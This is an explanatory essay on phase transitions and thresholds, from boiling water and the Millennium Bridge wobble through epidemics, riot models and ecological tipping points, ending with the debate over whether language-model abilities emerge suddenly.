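# Phase transitions as a thinking tool: why small changes can flip whole systems

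## What a phase transition is, and how Stodden and Mauboussin made it a thinking tool

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale state of a system when some condition passes a critical value. The term comes from physics, where the standard example is boiling water. People also apply it more loosely to markets, crowds, epidemics and, lately, artificial intelligence, when steady pressure seems to have little effect for a long time and then a large effect all at once. Trend extrapolation, which forecasts by extending the curve that fits past data, works well for such systems up to the transition and fails there.

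The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin gave phase transitions a chapter in *Think Twice* (2009), a book on bad decisions. In *Phase Transitions And Scale Transitions* (2011), the information scientist Victoria Stodden offered them to general readers as a way to think about systems that grow. Both writers borrow the idea from physics and recommend it as a general aid to judgement.

### Heated water

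When someone heats a pan of water at sea level, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being changed gradually. Density can serve as the order parameter, the quantity that shows which state the system is in. The water's density falls by about 4 percent between 20 °C and 99 °C, then by a factor of roughly 1,600 when the liquid turns to steam at 100 °C. In the broad usage that has spread beyond physics, the critical point is the value of the control parameter at which the state changes.

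Physicists use that phrase more narrowly. For them, the critical point of water lies at 647 K (374 °C) and a pressure of 22 megapascals, and beyond it liquid and gas are no longer distinct. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, describe how liquid water can become gas without a jump in density. If you heat the liquid past 647 K under high pressure, lower the pressure below 22 megapascals, and then let it cool, it ends up as ordinary gas. Whether a system jumps between two states or changes gradually can therefore depend on the path, so a forecaster who knows only that both states exist can't conclude that a jump is coming.

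In some phase transitions, the order parameter does not jump. As iron warms, its magnetisation shrinks continuously, reaches zero at 1043 K and stays there. The abrupt change is in how the iron behaves on either side of that temperature. Physicists call this a continuous transition and boiling a first-order one.

The strict definition covers both, but under it no finite collection of molecules can undergo a phase transition. Physicists derive quantities such as density from a function called the free energy, and they define a phase transition as a point where that function stops being smooth, meaning that it can't be differentiated indefinitely. Statistical mechanics, which explains bulk matter by its particles, builds the free energy from the logarithm of a sum of exponential terms, one for each energy the system can have. Each term is smooth, so a finite sum of them is smooth, and so is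 its logarithm. In 1944 Lars Onsager got around this for a simple model of a magnet by letting the number of particles and the volume grow to infinity together while the density stayed fixed. The break in smoothness appears in that limit.

Pans of water are finite. Norton, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, points out that if only infinite systems had phase transitions, every observed case of melting ice would refute the atomic theory of matter. He treats the infinite system as a convenience. In real matter the change is very steep but not vertical, and it gets steeper as the number of particles grows. A glass of water holds nearly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, so no instrument could detect the difference from a vertical change. But in a crowd of 160 people, the threshold can be visibly blurred, and it can move from one trial to the next.

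Norton also discusses Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", whose title became the slogan for this line of thought. Anderson, a physicist, compared small molecules with large ones. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid of four atoms that repeatedly turns itself inside out. A large sugar molecule never flips into its mirror image, although the same laws govern both molecules. Anderson concluded that nobody can understand large aggregates by "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". Norton accepts this for phase transitions but lists cases where the extrapolation works. For example, the pressure of an ideal gas is the average pressure due to a single molecule multiplied by the number of molecules. Adding more parts therefore doesn't always produce new behavior, and someone has to show in each case that the parts interact in a way that does.

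### Stodden's scale transitions

Stodden wrote her essay for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. The 2011 question was which scientific concept would improve everybody's cognitive toolkit. The phase transition attracts her because the new state looks unrelated to the old one. A person who had met water only as a liquid would hardly have guessed at steam. She mentions that scholars already use the term for the shift from hunting and gathering to farming, and for abrupt changes in the performance of statistical algorithms as their parameters vary. She grants that the physical definition is exact but proposes using the idea less strictly. She calls an unexpected outcome of an increase in scale a "scale transition".

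Stodden gives several examples. Large markets can surprise people: rent control can reduce the supply of affordable housing, and a minimum wage can reduce the supply of low-paid jobs. (Economists still disagree about the size of the effect on jobs, and about whether modest minimum wages have it at all.) Better communication produces new ideas by connecting people who would never have met. Massive computation has made scientific results harder to reproduce, because researchers find it harder to share their data and code than to describe what they did.

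The last of these, which concerns scale, is the most instructive. Few people would have predicted that more computing power would weaken one of the basic checks in science. But Stodden identifies no threshold, and the problem could plausibly have grown gradually as data sets and programs got larger. Someone extrapolating from the early years might have foreseen it.

She distinguishes her idea from the sociologist Robert Merton's "unanticipated consequences". A scale transition belongs to a system and must come from growth, whereas Merton's concept concerns the purposeful behaviour of individuals. Her rent-control example fits this distinction badly. A legislature that caps rents is acting on purpose, and if landlords respond by letting fewer flats, that is an unanticipated consequence in Merton's sense, in a small town as much as in a large city.

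Her mathematical example is wrong as it stands. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For pins in a flat board, a rubber band stretched around them would trace it. Stodden asserts that in more than three dimensions the points of a cloud always lie on their convex hull. But if the centre of a four-dimensional cube is added to its 16 corners, the centre lies inside the hull, just as it would in three dimensions.

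A similar claim is true of random points. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 that if points are scattered evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions, with *d* large, all of them are almost certainly corners of the hull when their number is somewhat below 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>, and some almost certainly are not when it is somewhat above. In 100 dimensions the threshold is near 10<sup>15</sup> points, far more than most data sets contain, so in practice every point is a corner. In four dimensions, nearly all the points in a large cloud lie inside the hull. David Donoho and Jared Tanner later studied points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, with their number in fixed proportion to the dimension, and found that in high dimensions the straight line between any two of the points runs along the surface of the hull.

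So Stodden is right that intuition trained on three dimensions fails here. The corrected example supports her argument better than the original, because Bárány and Füredi's theorem describes something very like a phase transition, although she says that none has taken place in the mathematical sense. The number of points is the control parameter, and the chance that all of them are corners is the order parameter.

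Stodden calls her concept "purposefully loose", a framework for noticing when intuition leads people astray in large systems. It is reasonable as a prompt to stop and check, but hard to test as a claim about the world, because an outcome that one person finds unexpected may be what another person expected.

### Mauboussin's "grand ah-whooms"

Mauboussin's chapter 7 is titled "Grand Ah-Whooms". The phrase comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), in which a scientist invents ice-nine, a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. When some of it falls into the sea, the oceans freeze with a grand ah-whoom. The science writer Philip Ball later used the sound as a name for phase transitions, and Mauboussin took it from him. It only partly suits his purpose, because the freezing in the novel spreads by itself from a crystal, without anyone cooling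 the sea towards a critical temperature.

The chapter argues that in some systems, small increases in a cause have small effects until a critical point, when one more has an enormous effect. Water in a freezer tray stays liquid as it cools, until one more small drop in temperature turns it to ice. People who judge such a system by its recent behaviour will feel safest just before it changes. The chapter's mostly defensive advice is to find out how outcomes are distributed in the system, including extreme ones, watch for moments when many people begin to act alike, distrust forecasters, and prepare so that a surprise does little harm or even helps.

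This fits the plan of the whole book. In *Michael J. Mauboussin*, an interview with Morris, he described *Think Twice* as a catalogue of situations in which the quick, automatic answer is wrong. He said readers should learn these situations, recognise them when they arise and then slow down. In Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin, Interview No. 4*, he said people can train their intuition in stable, linear activities such as chess. He thinks they cannot do so in unstable, non-linear fields, and that they seldom ask which kind of field they are in.

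### The Millennium Bridge

The chapter's subtitle is "How Ten Brits Made the Millennium Bridge Wobble". The bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames in London, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When the crowd was dense, the deck swung from side to side, by about 70 millimetres on the centre span, and people held on to the balustrades. When the crowd thinned or stopped walking, the swaying died down. The bridge closed two days later.

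Arup, the engineering firm that had designed the bridge, spent the summer running experiments with people walking on moving platforms in laboratories and with crowds on the deck itself. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) describes the best-known test. The engineers had employees walk on the bridge and added more of them group by group, while an accelerometer recorded the sideways motion. The deck moved fairly little at first, but over a small increase in numbers it began to swing so strongly that the engineers hurried everyone off. In the usual account, Mauboussin's ten Britons are the group that increased the crowd from 156 to 166.

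Two of Arup's engineers, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, explained the result in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. The tests showed that the average sideways force from each walker is proportional to the deck's sideways velocity. Walkers push the bridge in the direction it is already moving, and they push harder as it moves faster. Every structure has some damping, internal friction that drains energy from a vibration, and each walker in effect cancels a little of it. Up to a certain number of walkers, some damping remains and any sway dies away. Beyond that number, the sway reinforces itself until people can no longer walk normally.

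Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the critical number that follows from this rule:

N = 4πcfM / μk

Here c is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop all oscillation, f is the bridge's natural sideways frequency, and M is the mass that takes part in the motion. The factor μ depends on where people stand (0.5 if they spread evenly along a span that bends in a simple arc), and k is the force per walker for each unit of deck velocity, which Arup put at 300 newton-seconds per metre. The size of the sway does not appear in the formula. If the sway doubles, the energy lost to damping and the energy the walkers supply both quadruple, so only the number of walkers determines which is larger. That is why people could not tell from a quiet deck that it was close to swaying, and why Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith concluded that a bridge's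 good record under smaller crowds does not predict how it will behave under a critical one.

The best-known explanation for why walkers push with the deck and not against it is that they fall into step. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) models each walker as having a natural pace, which a moving deck nudges towards its own rhythm. Below a critical number of walkers, the footsteps stay scattered and the bridge lies still. Above it, people whose pace is close to the bridge's frequency lock on to its motion and drive it further, while the others drift in and out of phase and do no net work. The critical number rises with the bridge's damping and stiffness, and falls with the force of each step, people's sensitivity to the motion, and the share of people who naturally walk near the bridge's frequency.

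That model gives a typical sway of 20 millimetres on the north span, about what Arup measured, and the proportionality between force and velocity follows from it. But it did not predict the critical number. Nobody had measured how sensitive walkers are to a swaying floor, so Strogatz and colleagues chose the sensitivity that made their formula match the test.

Their analysis also complicates the story of the ten Britons. Near the critical number, the sway grows very slowly. With the fitted values, the critical number is 148, and with 164 people on the bridge the sway would take about 200 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, longer than the engineers waited before adding the next group. (The real bridge responded two or three times faster than the simulation.) By this analysis, the deck was already unstable with 156 people on it, and the last ten arrived while the wobble was still building.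 The sway that the bridge settles into also rises continuously from zero as the crowd passes the critical number, so the model is more like the iron than the boiling water.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that the wobble starts without walkers falling into step. When two people put a foot down at the same moment in mirror-image postures, one pushes left and the other pushes equally hard to the right, so on a still deck the forces cancel. If the deck slides left beneath them, one person's leg comes closer to upright and the other's leans further. The forces then no longer cancel, even though neither person has changed pace, and the remaining force points the way the deck is moving. Averaged over a crowd walking out of step, this effect reduces the damping. The critical number of walkers is the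 bridge's own damping divided by the average amount that one walker removes.

They tested this on three computer models of walking, adding pedestrians one at a time, up to 275. In one model the walkers could not synchronise, yet the bridge still became unstable. In the other two they could, but they fell into step only after the swaying started. Observations from real bridges support this. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, video showed at most 20 percent of the crowd in step. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed in two patterns at once during a balloon festival, and neither matched the average walking pace. The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something similar four days after the London opening, when he compared the crowd to people trying to keep their balance in a small boat. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* now also describes people making the motion worse by trying to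 steady themselves.

A weakness of the simulations is that their result depends on how people place their feet on a moving surface. Under one plausible rule, walkers damp the bridge's motion instead of amplifying it, and there is little laboratory evidence on which rule people follow. Even so, the field observations are hard to reconcile with synchrony as the trigger, and Belykh and colleagues have the stronger argument.

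Both camps agree that there is a critical number, but it is hard to calculate. With the mass, frequency and damping that Strogatz and colleagues use for the north span, Low and Burnton's formula gives about 73 walkers, less than half of what the test found. Belykh and colleagues assume more than two and a half times as much damping for a span of the same mass. In Popular Science's *We'd rather that bridges never wobbled—but here's why they do*, Belykh says that 164 people might have no effect and that one or two more could set the bridge wobbling. But Low and Burnton report that in the tests the instability did not always begin as soon as the crowd exceeded the critical number, as if it needed a trigger such as a gust of wind. In the simulations of Strogatz and colleagues, the critical number varied between runs, depending on the order in which people stepped on.

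### Three claims in one

The bridge is a good teaching example because three different things were true of it at once, and people using the thinking tool tend to treat them as one.

There was a critical number of walkers, or threshold, below which sway died out and above which it grew. A system can have a threshold without being large or having feedback. A bath overflows when the water reaches the rim, but the spill doesn't make more water come out of the tap. Supporting a claim that a threshold exists requires measurements on both sides of the supposed critical point, close enough together to rule out a merely steep slope.

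The crowd also did something that no single walker does, which illustrates Anderson's point and the core of Stodden's essay. Evidence for this kind of change has to come from comparing small systems with large ones, and the change may be entirely gradual. Stodden's example, irreproducible computational science, is a difference in kind that could have arrived gradually, in which case a forecaster who waited for a jump would have missed it.

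Finally, feedback magnified a small disturbance, since the deck's motion made the walkers exert forces that increased it. Vonnegut's ice-nine, a seed that converts everything around it, is a pure example of this. But feedback does not always produce a sudden flip. Money at compound interest also grows in proportion to itself, yet it follows a predictable curve. The bridge was different because the feedback first had to overcome damping.

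## How a small change flips a system, and whether the flip can be foreseen

The sway on the Millennium Bridge could grow only once feedback from the walkers exceeded the damping. Simple arithmetic shows how similar thresholds arise elsewhere, and what someone would predict from data collected below them.

### A chain reaction

Suppose each event causes R others on average. In an epidemic, R is the average number of people one patient infects. The first case leads to R more, those lead to R<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R<sup>2</sup> + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Above 1, each round is on average larger than the last, and the total can grow until nobody is left to infect.

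R is the control parameter here. A health official who had watched it rise from 0 to 0.5 would have seen the average outbreak grow from one case to two. A straight line through those points predicts 2.8 cases at R = 0.9, where the true average is 10. At R = 1.1 it predicts 3.2 cases, but an outbreak could then sweep through the population. The official would do better to plot 1 divided by the average outbreak size, because this equals 1 − R and falls in a straight line to zero at the critical point, R = 1. Extrapolating the trend works here, but only for someone who knows the mechanism well enough to pick the right quantity.

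An outbreak can die out by chance even when R, the average number of people each patient infects, is above the threshold of 1. If the number each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, about 82 percent of outbreaks die out when R is 1.1. Three in a row would all die out more than half the time, so a few such outbreaks are weak evidence that R is below 1.

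### Links in a network

Now suppose that links form at random among a very large number of people, with c links per person on average. The order parameter is S, the share of people in the largest connected cluster. A person is outside that cluster only if none of their links leads into it. Such links average cS per person, and the chance of having none is e<sup>−cS</sup>. That chance must equal 1 − S, the share of people outside, so

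S = 1 − e<sup>−cS</sup>

S = 0 always satisfies this equation, and it is the only solution up to c = 1. Above that, a second solution appears and describes the network, with S at about 0.18 when c = 1.1, 0.58 when c = 1.5 and 0.80 when c = 2. Someone who measured the share at c = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would find it close to zero each time and would forecast the same for c = 2, where four fifths of the people are in one cluster. S climbs steeply but starts from zero, so the transition is continuous, as in heated iron.

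The average size of a person's cluster would have given warning of the change. Tracing links outwards from one person is itself a chain reaction, so below the threshold this average is 1/(1 − c) members. It is 2 at c = 0.5 and 10 at c = 0.9, while the largest cluster's share of the network is still negligible.

### Granovetter's crowd

Both of these models treat people as interchangeable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how much can depend on the differences between them. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

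Then he gave the person with threshold 1 a threshold of 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer who had seen several such crowds would expect one rioter next time too, and could not tell from the count of past rioters that lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would cause a full riot.

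You can find where a crowd ends up by taking the share of people rioting now, working out what share have thresholds at or below it, and repeating until the share stops changing. Granovetter did this for bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25, using the standard deviation as the control parameter. At a standard deviation of 11, the rule gives about 1.7 rioters, and at 12 it gives about 4. A straight line through those values predicts about 6 at 13, but the rule gives nearly 100. At roughly 12.2, the level where the riot used to stall disappears, so the riot grows until almost everyone has joined.

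Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent of the crowd. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent have one starter but nobody willing to join a lone rioter. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, though all are drawn from the same population. He concluded that inferring what people want from what a crowd does is risky.

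The extreme fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the crowd's exact make-up, and so easier to predict. This is plausible, because a gap in the thresholds stops the chain only if nobody acts before their own threshold is reached.

### Slower recovery as a warning

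In these models, anyone who knows R, c or the thresholds can calculate the critical point, but usually nobody can do this for a lake or a fishery. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that appear in many systems regardless of their details. The main one is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears some kinds of critical point.

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare the system to a ball in a well. When the sides are steep, a nudged ball soon rolls back to the bottom. As the sides flatten, it returns more slowly, and eventually nothing holds it. (Ecologists and climate scientists usually call the critical point a tipping point, often implying that the change is abrupt and hard to reverse.)

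If a disturbance shrinks at a rate of λ per day, it falls to 37 percent of its original size after 1/λ days, which is one day when λ is 1 and ten days when λ is 0.1. The most direct test is to disturb the system and time its recovery, but observers often can't do that, so they look for two signs of slow recovery in ordinary records. The first is autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. For daily readings in this simple case it equals e<sup>−λ</sup>, which rises from 0.37 to 0.90 as λ falls from 1 to 0.1. The second is variance, which measures the size of the fluctuations. It is proportional to 1/λ, so it rises tenfold over the same range, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

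Ecologists knew of the effect by 1984. In 2009, a review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues presented it as a general early-warning signal, and researchers have since looked for it in many fields. Some of the best evidence comes from lakes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in a Wisconsin lake, where Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish until the food web changed state. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the change. In the sediments of another lake, researchers found that the water had flickered between clear and turbid for years before it turned turbid for good.

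### Flips without warning, and warnings without flips

The signal requires a slow approach to the critical point. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, describe several ways in which a system can change state without one:

- A single shock can push it out of its current state, as an asteroid did to much of life on Earth about 65 million years ago.
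- Ordinary random fluctuations can occasionally add up to a push that is large enough, with no change in outside conditions.
- Conditions can change faster than the system can adjust. An ecosystem might survive a given amount of warming over a thousand years and collapse under the same amount in a hundred.
- A system can look settled for a long time while it is still drifting, and then shift long after the change that set it moving.

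Dakos and colleagues think that a system may give some warning when conditions change too fast, but they expect little or none when random fluctuations cause the flip. In practice the causes mix, because a random fluctuation can flip a system that changing conditions have already moved close to its critical point. The flip can therefore come earlier than forecast, even when the estimate of the critical point is correct.

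Warning signs can also give false alarms. Systems recover more slowly before smooth changes too, so slower recovery doesn't show that a jump is coming. Masuda (2026) points out in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* that variance rises whenever random disturbances get stronger, even if the system is as stable as ever. A run of bad weather could have this effect on a lake.

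Masuda's remedy is to look at the shape of the rise in variance. Near a critical point, variance should follow a particular curve that accelerates towards infinity, whereas an ordinary trend is closer to a straight line. His method raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better than the line three times in a row. In 100 simulated runs of a system with a critical point near 3.08, the alarm always came before the critical point. The method was less reliable at estimating where that point was. When the alarm came before the control parameter reached 2.4, the estimate was well below the true value, and later alarms gave estimates that varied considerably from run to run. Each run also had 100 readings at each of up to 50 settings of the control parameter, far more than most ecologists have.

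### Tests on real systems

Dakos and colleagues reviewed some 20 years of case studies and found that most early warnings had performed well. Broader tests have been much less favourable. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) cites one by Burthe and colleagues, who examined 126 long-term records of the abundance of marine and freshwater organisms. Of the 170 results for variance, 9 percent were correct warnings, 53 percent were false alarms and 38 percent were missed shifts, so about one alarm in seven was right. Autocorrelation did little better, with 13 percent correct warnings and 47 percent false alarms. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that the signals were of limited use even for lakes, where theory suggests they are most likely to work.

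Part of the gap may come from how researchers choose their cases. By studying a system that has already flipped, they can show that the signal came first, but not how often it appears in systems that don't flip.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether temperature records could warn of collapse in ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

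Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48 on daily averages, and 0.53 and 0.38 on the 20-minute readings. Average temperature, which doesn't depend on the theory of critical points, scored higher on both, at 0.57 and 0.66. All of these scores are imprecise because the study had only ten hives.

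Simulations in the same study help explain the failure. In a standard model of a bee colony, the warning signals appeared only after about 1,600 days of data, too late to help a beekeeper whose colony may die within one or two years. With one year of data, the researchers found no lasting signal at any sampling rate. In real hives, temperature also sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank, and bee deaths can rise too quickly for the method, which assumes a slow approach to the tipping point.

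Critical slowing down still has a sound mathematical basis and has shown up in experiments, but these results count against using it as a general warning sign. It is most useful where there is already good reason to expect a critical point, the system approaches that point slowly, and frequent measurements cover a long period.

### How common thresholds are

Whether to expect a critical point depends partly on how common they are. The largest attempt to find out in ecology is a 2020 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by the marine ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues. They assembled 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observations, grouped into 36 sets. Each measurement recorded how strongly an ecological process, such as plant growth or soil respiration, responded to a pressure such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of species.

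If thresholds were common, the responses should change in character once the pressure was high enough. The response varied with the pressure in 23 of the 36 sets, but the spread of responses changed significantly in only eight. The pattern fit a new kind of response above a threshold in only three of those: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and soil microbes under fertiliser. None of the 36 sets had responses in two separate clumps, which would be expected if ecosystems sat in one of two distinct states. Mostly, stronger pressure brought gradually larger and more varied effects, and even weak pressure sometimes had a large effect.

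Hillebrand's team demonstrated an important weakness in their own study. When they ran their tests on artificial data with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide the thresholds. Pooling data can also hide thresholds. If one lake flips at a low level of pollution and another at a high level, a graph of many lakes can show a smooth slope even though every lake jumped.

Four researchers made this objection in a published 2021 reply and pointed to many documented shifts in individual ecosystems. *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems* (Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls tipping points "ubiquitous". One of its examples is the collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery in the early 1990s, which put about 35,000 fishers and plant workers out of work. *Special feature*, an introduction to a set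 of papers on long-term records, adds that sediments contain evidence of repeated ecosystem reorganisations that short experiments would miss.

Hillebrand's team answered that a list of positive cases can't show how common thresholds are, because a study that looks for one and finds nothing is less likely to be published. This is a strong point, and their own data largely avoid the problem, since most of the original researchers were not looking for thresholds. But thresholds are so easily hidden in such data that the data can't show they are rare. The frequency of thresholds remains unknown and probably differs between kinds of system. According to USGS's *Ecological Thresholds, Abiotic Stress, and Climate Change* (2025), ecosystems already close to their physiological limits are especially prone to sudden change.

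The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. The 2021 reply cited experiments in which people who knew a threshold existed managed a shared resource more cautiously, even without knowing exactly where it was. Hillebrand's team objected that those people had been sure the threshold existed, and that in real fisheries and farms the official limit tends to become the target. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warned that anyone waiting for a clear tipping point may overlook small losses that add up.

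### "Tipping points" in climate science

Climate scientists have a similar argument about the phrase "tipping point". In 2024 Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that it has come to cover too many different things, and that thresholds nobody can locate do little to prompt action. Definitions do vary, as Hastings and colleagues note. Some require only that a small change in conditions has a large effect, while others also require the effect to be abrupt, irreversible, or both.

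Others still find the concept useful for identifying serious risks. According to a review in *Nature Geoscience*, summarised by Planetary Security Initiative (2025), four parts of the Earth system have become less stable in recent decades: the Greenland ice sheet, the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon. Critical slowing down is part of the evidence, but it has produced false alarms elsewhere, which is a reason to treat it as grounds for concern and not as a way to date a collapse.

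The phrase can also mislead by suggesting that everything is lost once a threshold has been crossed. Hastings and colleagues point out that some ecosystems respond slowly, so quick action could still rescue a coral reef that has already passed its critical point. In some systems, conditions can cross the threshold without lasting harm if they return soon enough.

### Questions to ask about a suspected threshold

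When someone suspects a threshold, the first step is to name the control parameter in measurable units. "Public anger" is not a suitable parameter for Granovetter's crowd, because two crowds with almost the same average threshold behaved in opposite ways, depending on how their thresholds were spread. It also helps to check that the parameter is changing, and slowly enough for the system to adjust.

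The next question is whether the change reinforces itself, and what limits it. In an epidemic, each infection causes others, while immunity and isolation leave fewer chances for the disease to spread. If nobody can say how one event makes the next more likely, there may still be a threshold, but there is no reason to expect the change to accelerate on its own.

The hardest question can be how near a system is to its critical point. Where the mechanism is known, calculating the distance, for example as 1 − R, is better than relying on any general warning sign. Where it isn't known, repeating a small, safe disturbance can help, because a system that takes longer to recover each time is losing stability. A calm record alone is little evidence that the critical point is far away, as the Millennium Bridge showed.

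Finally, a forecaster should decide in advance what evidence would count against a threshold. Closely spaced measurements from a single system would count against it if they followed a smooth curve through the supposed critical point and the noise was small enough for a jump to show. So would evidence that damping exceeds feedback across the whole range the system is likely to reach. A forecaster who can't name any such evidence has no basis for predicting a flip, and should start from the ordinary trend and allow a wide margin for error.

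## Do abilities of language models appear suddenly?

The main control parameter for language models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers measure it closely and raise it on purpose, so researchers can look for thresholds more directly than they can in a lake or a crowd. But researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they have found any.

The argument depends on two measures, the first of which is pretraining loss. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text by giving every possible token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2.2, the model typically gave the right token a probability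 of e<sup>−2.2</sup>, or about one in nine.

The other measure is the score on a particular task, such as addition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the smaller models' scores did not predict it.

### Smooth loss and abrupt scores

Loss falls so regularly as models grow that developers can calculate in advance roughly what a larger model will achieve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that performance on a single task can still jump abruptly. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1 percent of the sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 percent and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. One task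 is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so Ganguli and colleagues compared forecasting it to forecasting a single day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a season's average.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which gave them their name. They described the pattern as a phase transition, in which scores stay near chance up to a critical scale and then rise well above chance. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Google's LaMDA needed about 10<sup>23</sup>, five times as much, so the threshold for the same task can vary between models. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it.

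Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, did no better than guessing, so its developers wrongly suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested, using about eight times as much training compute.

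The idea caught on quickly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. *Emergence* (2025), an overview of the concept across the sciences, is too generous in crediting Wei and colleagues with making "phase transition" more than a metaphor for language models. Their definition requires an ability to be absent in small models and present in large ones, and a gradual improvement meets that condition once someone chooses a score that counts as "present". PaLM also came in only three sizes, each about eight times the size of the last, too far apart to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

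### Steinhardt's argument about risk

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had already warned in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that emergence could make AI systems change quickly. In early 2022 he developed the point in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts named after Anderson's essay. He argued that AI had repeatedly changed qualitatively as it grew, so people should expect more such changes. Some future failures would then not appear in any existing system, and they might arrive too quickly for people to act in time if they waited to see them first.

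In *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp ones. One of his examples, the rise of machine learning as data storage got cheaper, took years. Gradual changes like that support the claim that future systems will be different, but only sharp ones suggest that there may be no time to react.

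Steinhardt also admitted, in *More Is Different in Other Domains*, that extrapolating from four historical examples is "pretty sketchy". He relied instead on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology. That is weaker evidence for sharp changes, since ecologists still disagree about how common thresholds are. He also thought that well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a lot about future ones.

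### How scoring can create a jump

Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced the jumps to the way people scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

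| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has improved a lot, but it still fails almost nine times in ten. Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. On a 100-question test, a model at 0.5 would score zero about nine times in ten.

Nothing special happens at any value of *p*, so the curve is steep but has no critical point. A forecaster who knows the formula can straighten the curve by taking logarithms, much as the health official could by plotting 1 divided by the average outbreak size. GPT-3's addition scores also look less abrupt when converted to accuracy per digit. If a sum has four digits and each is right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the digits right.

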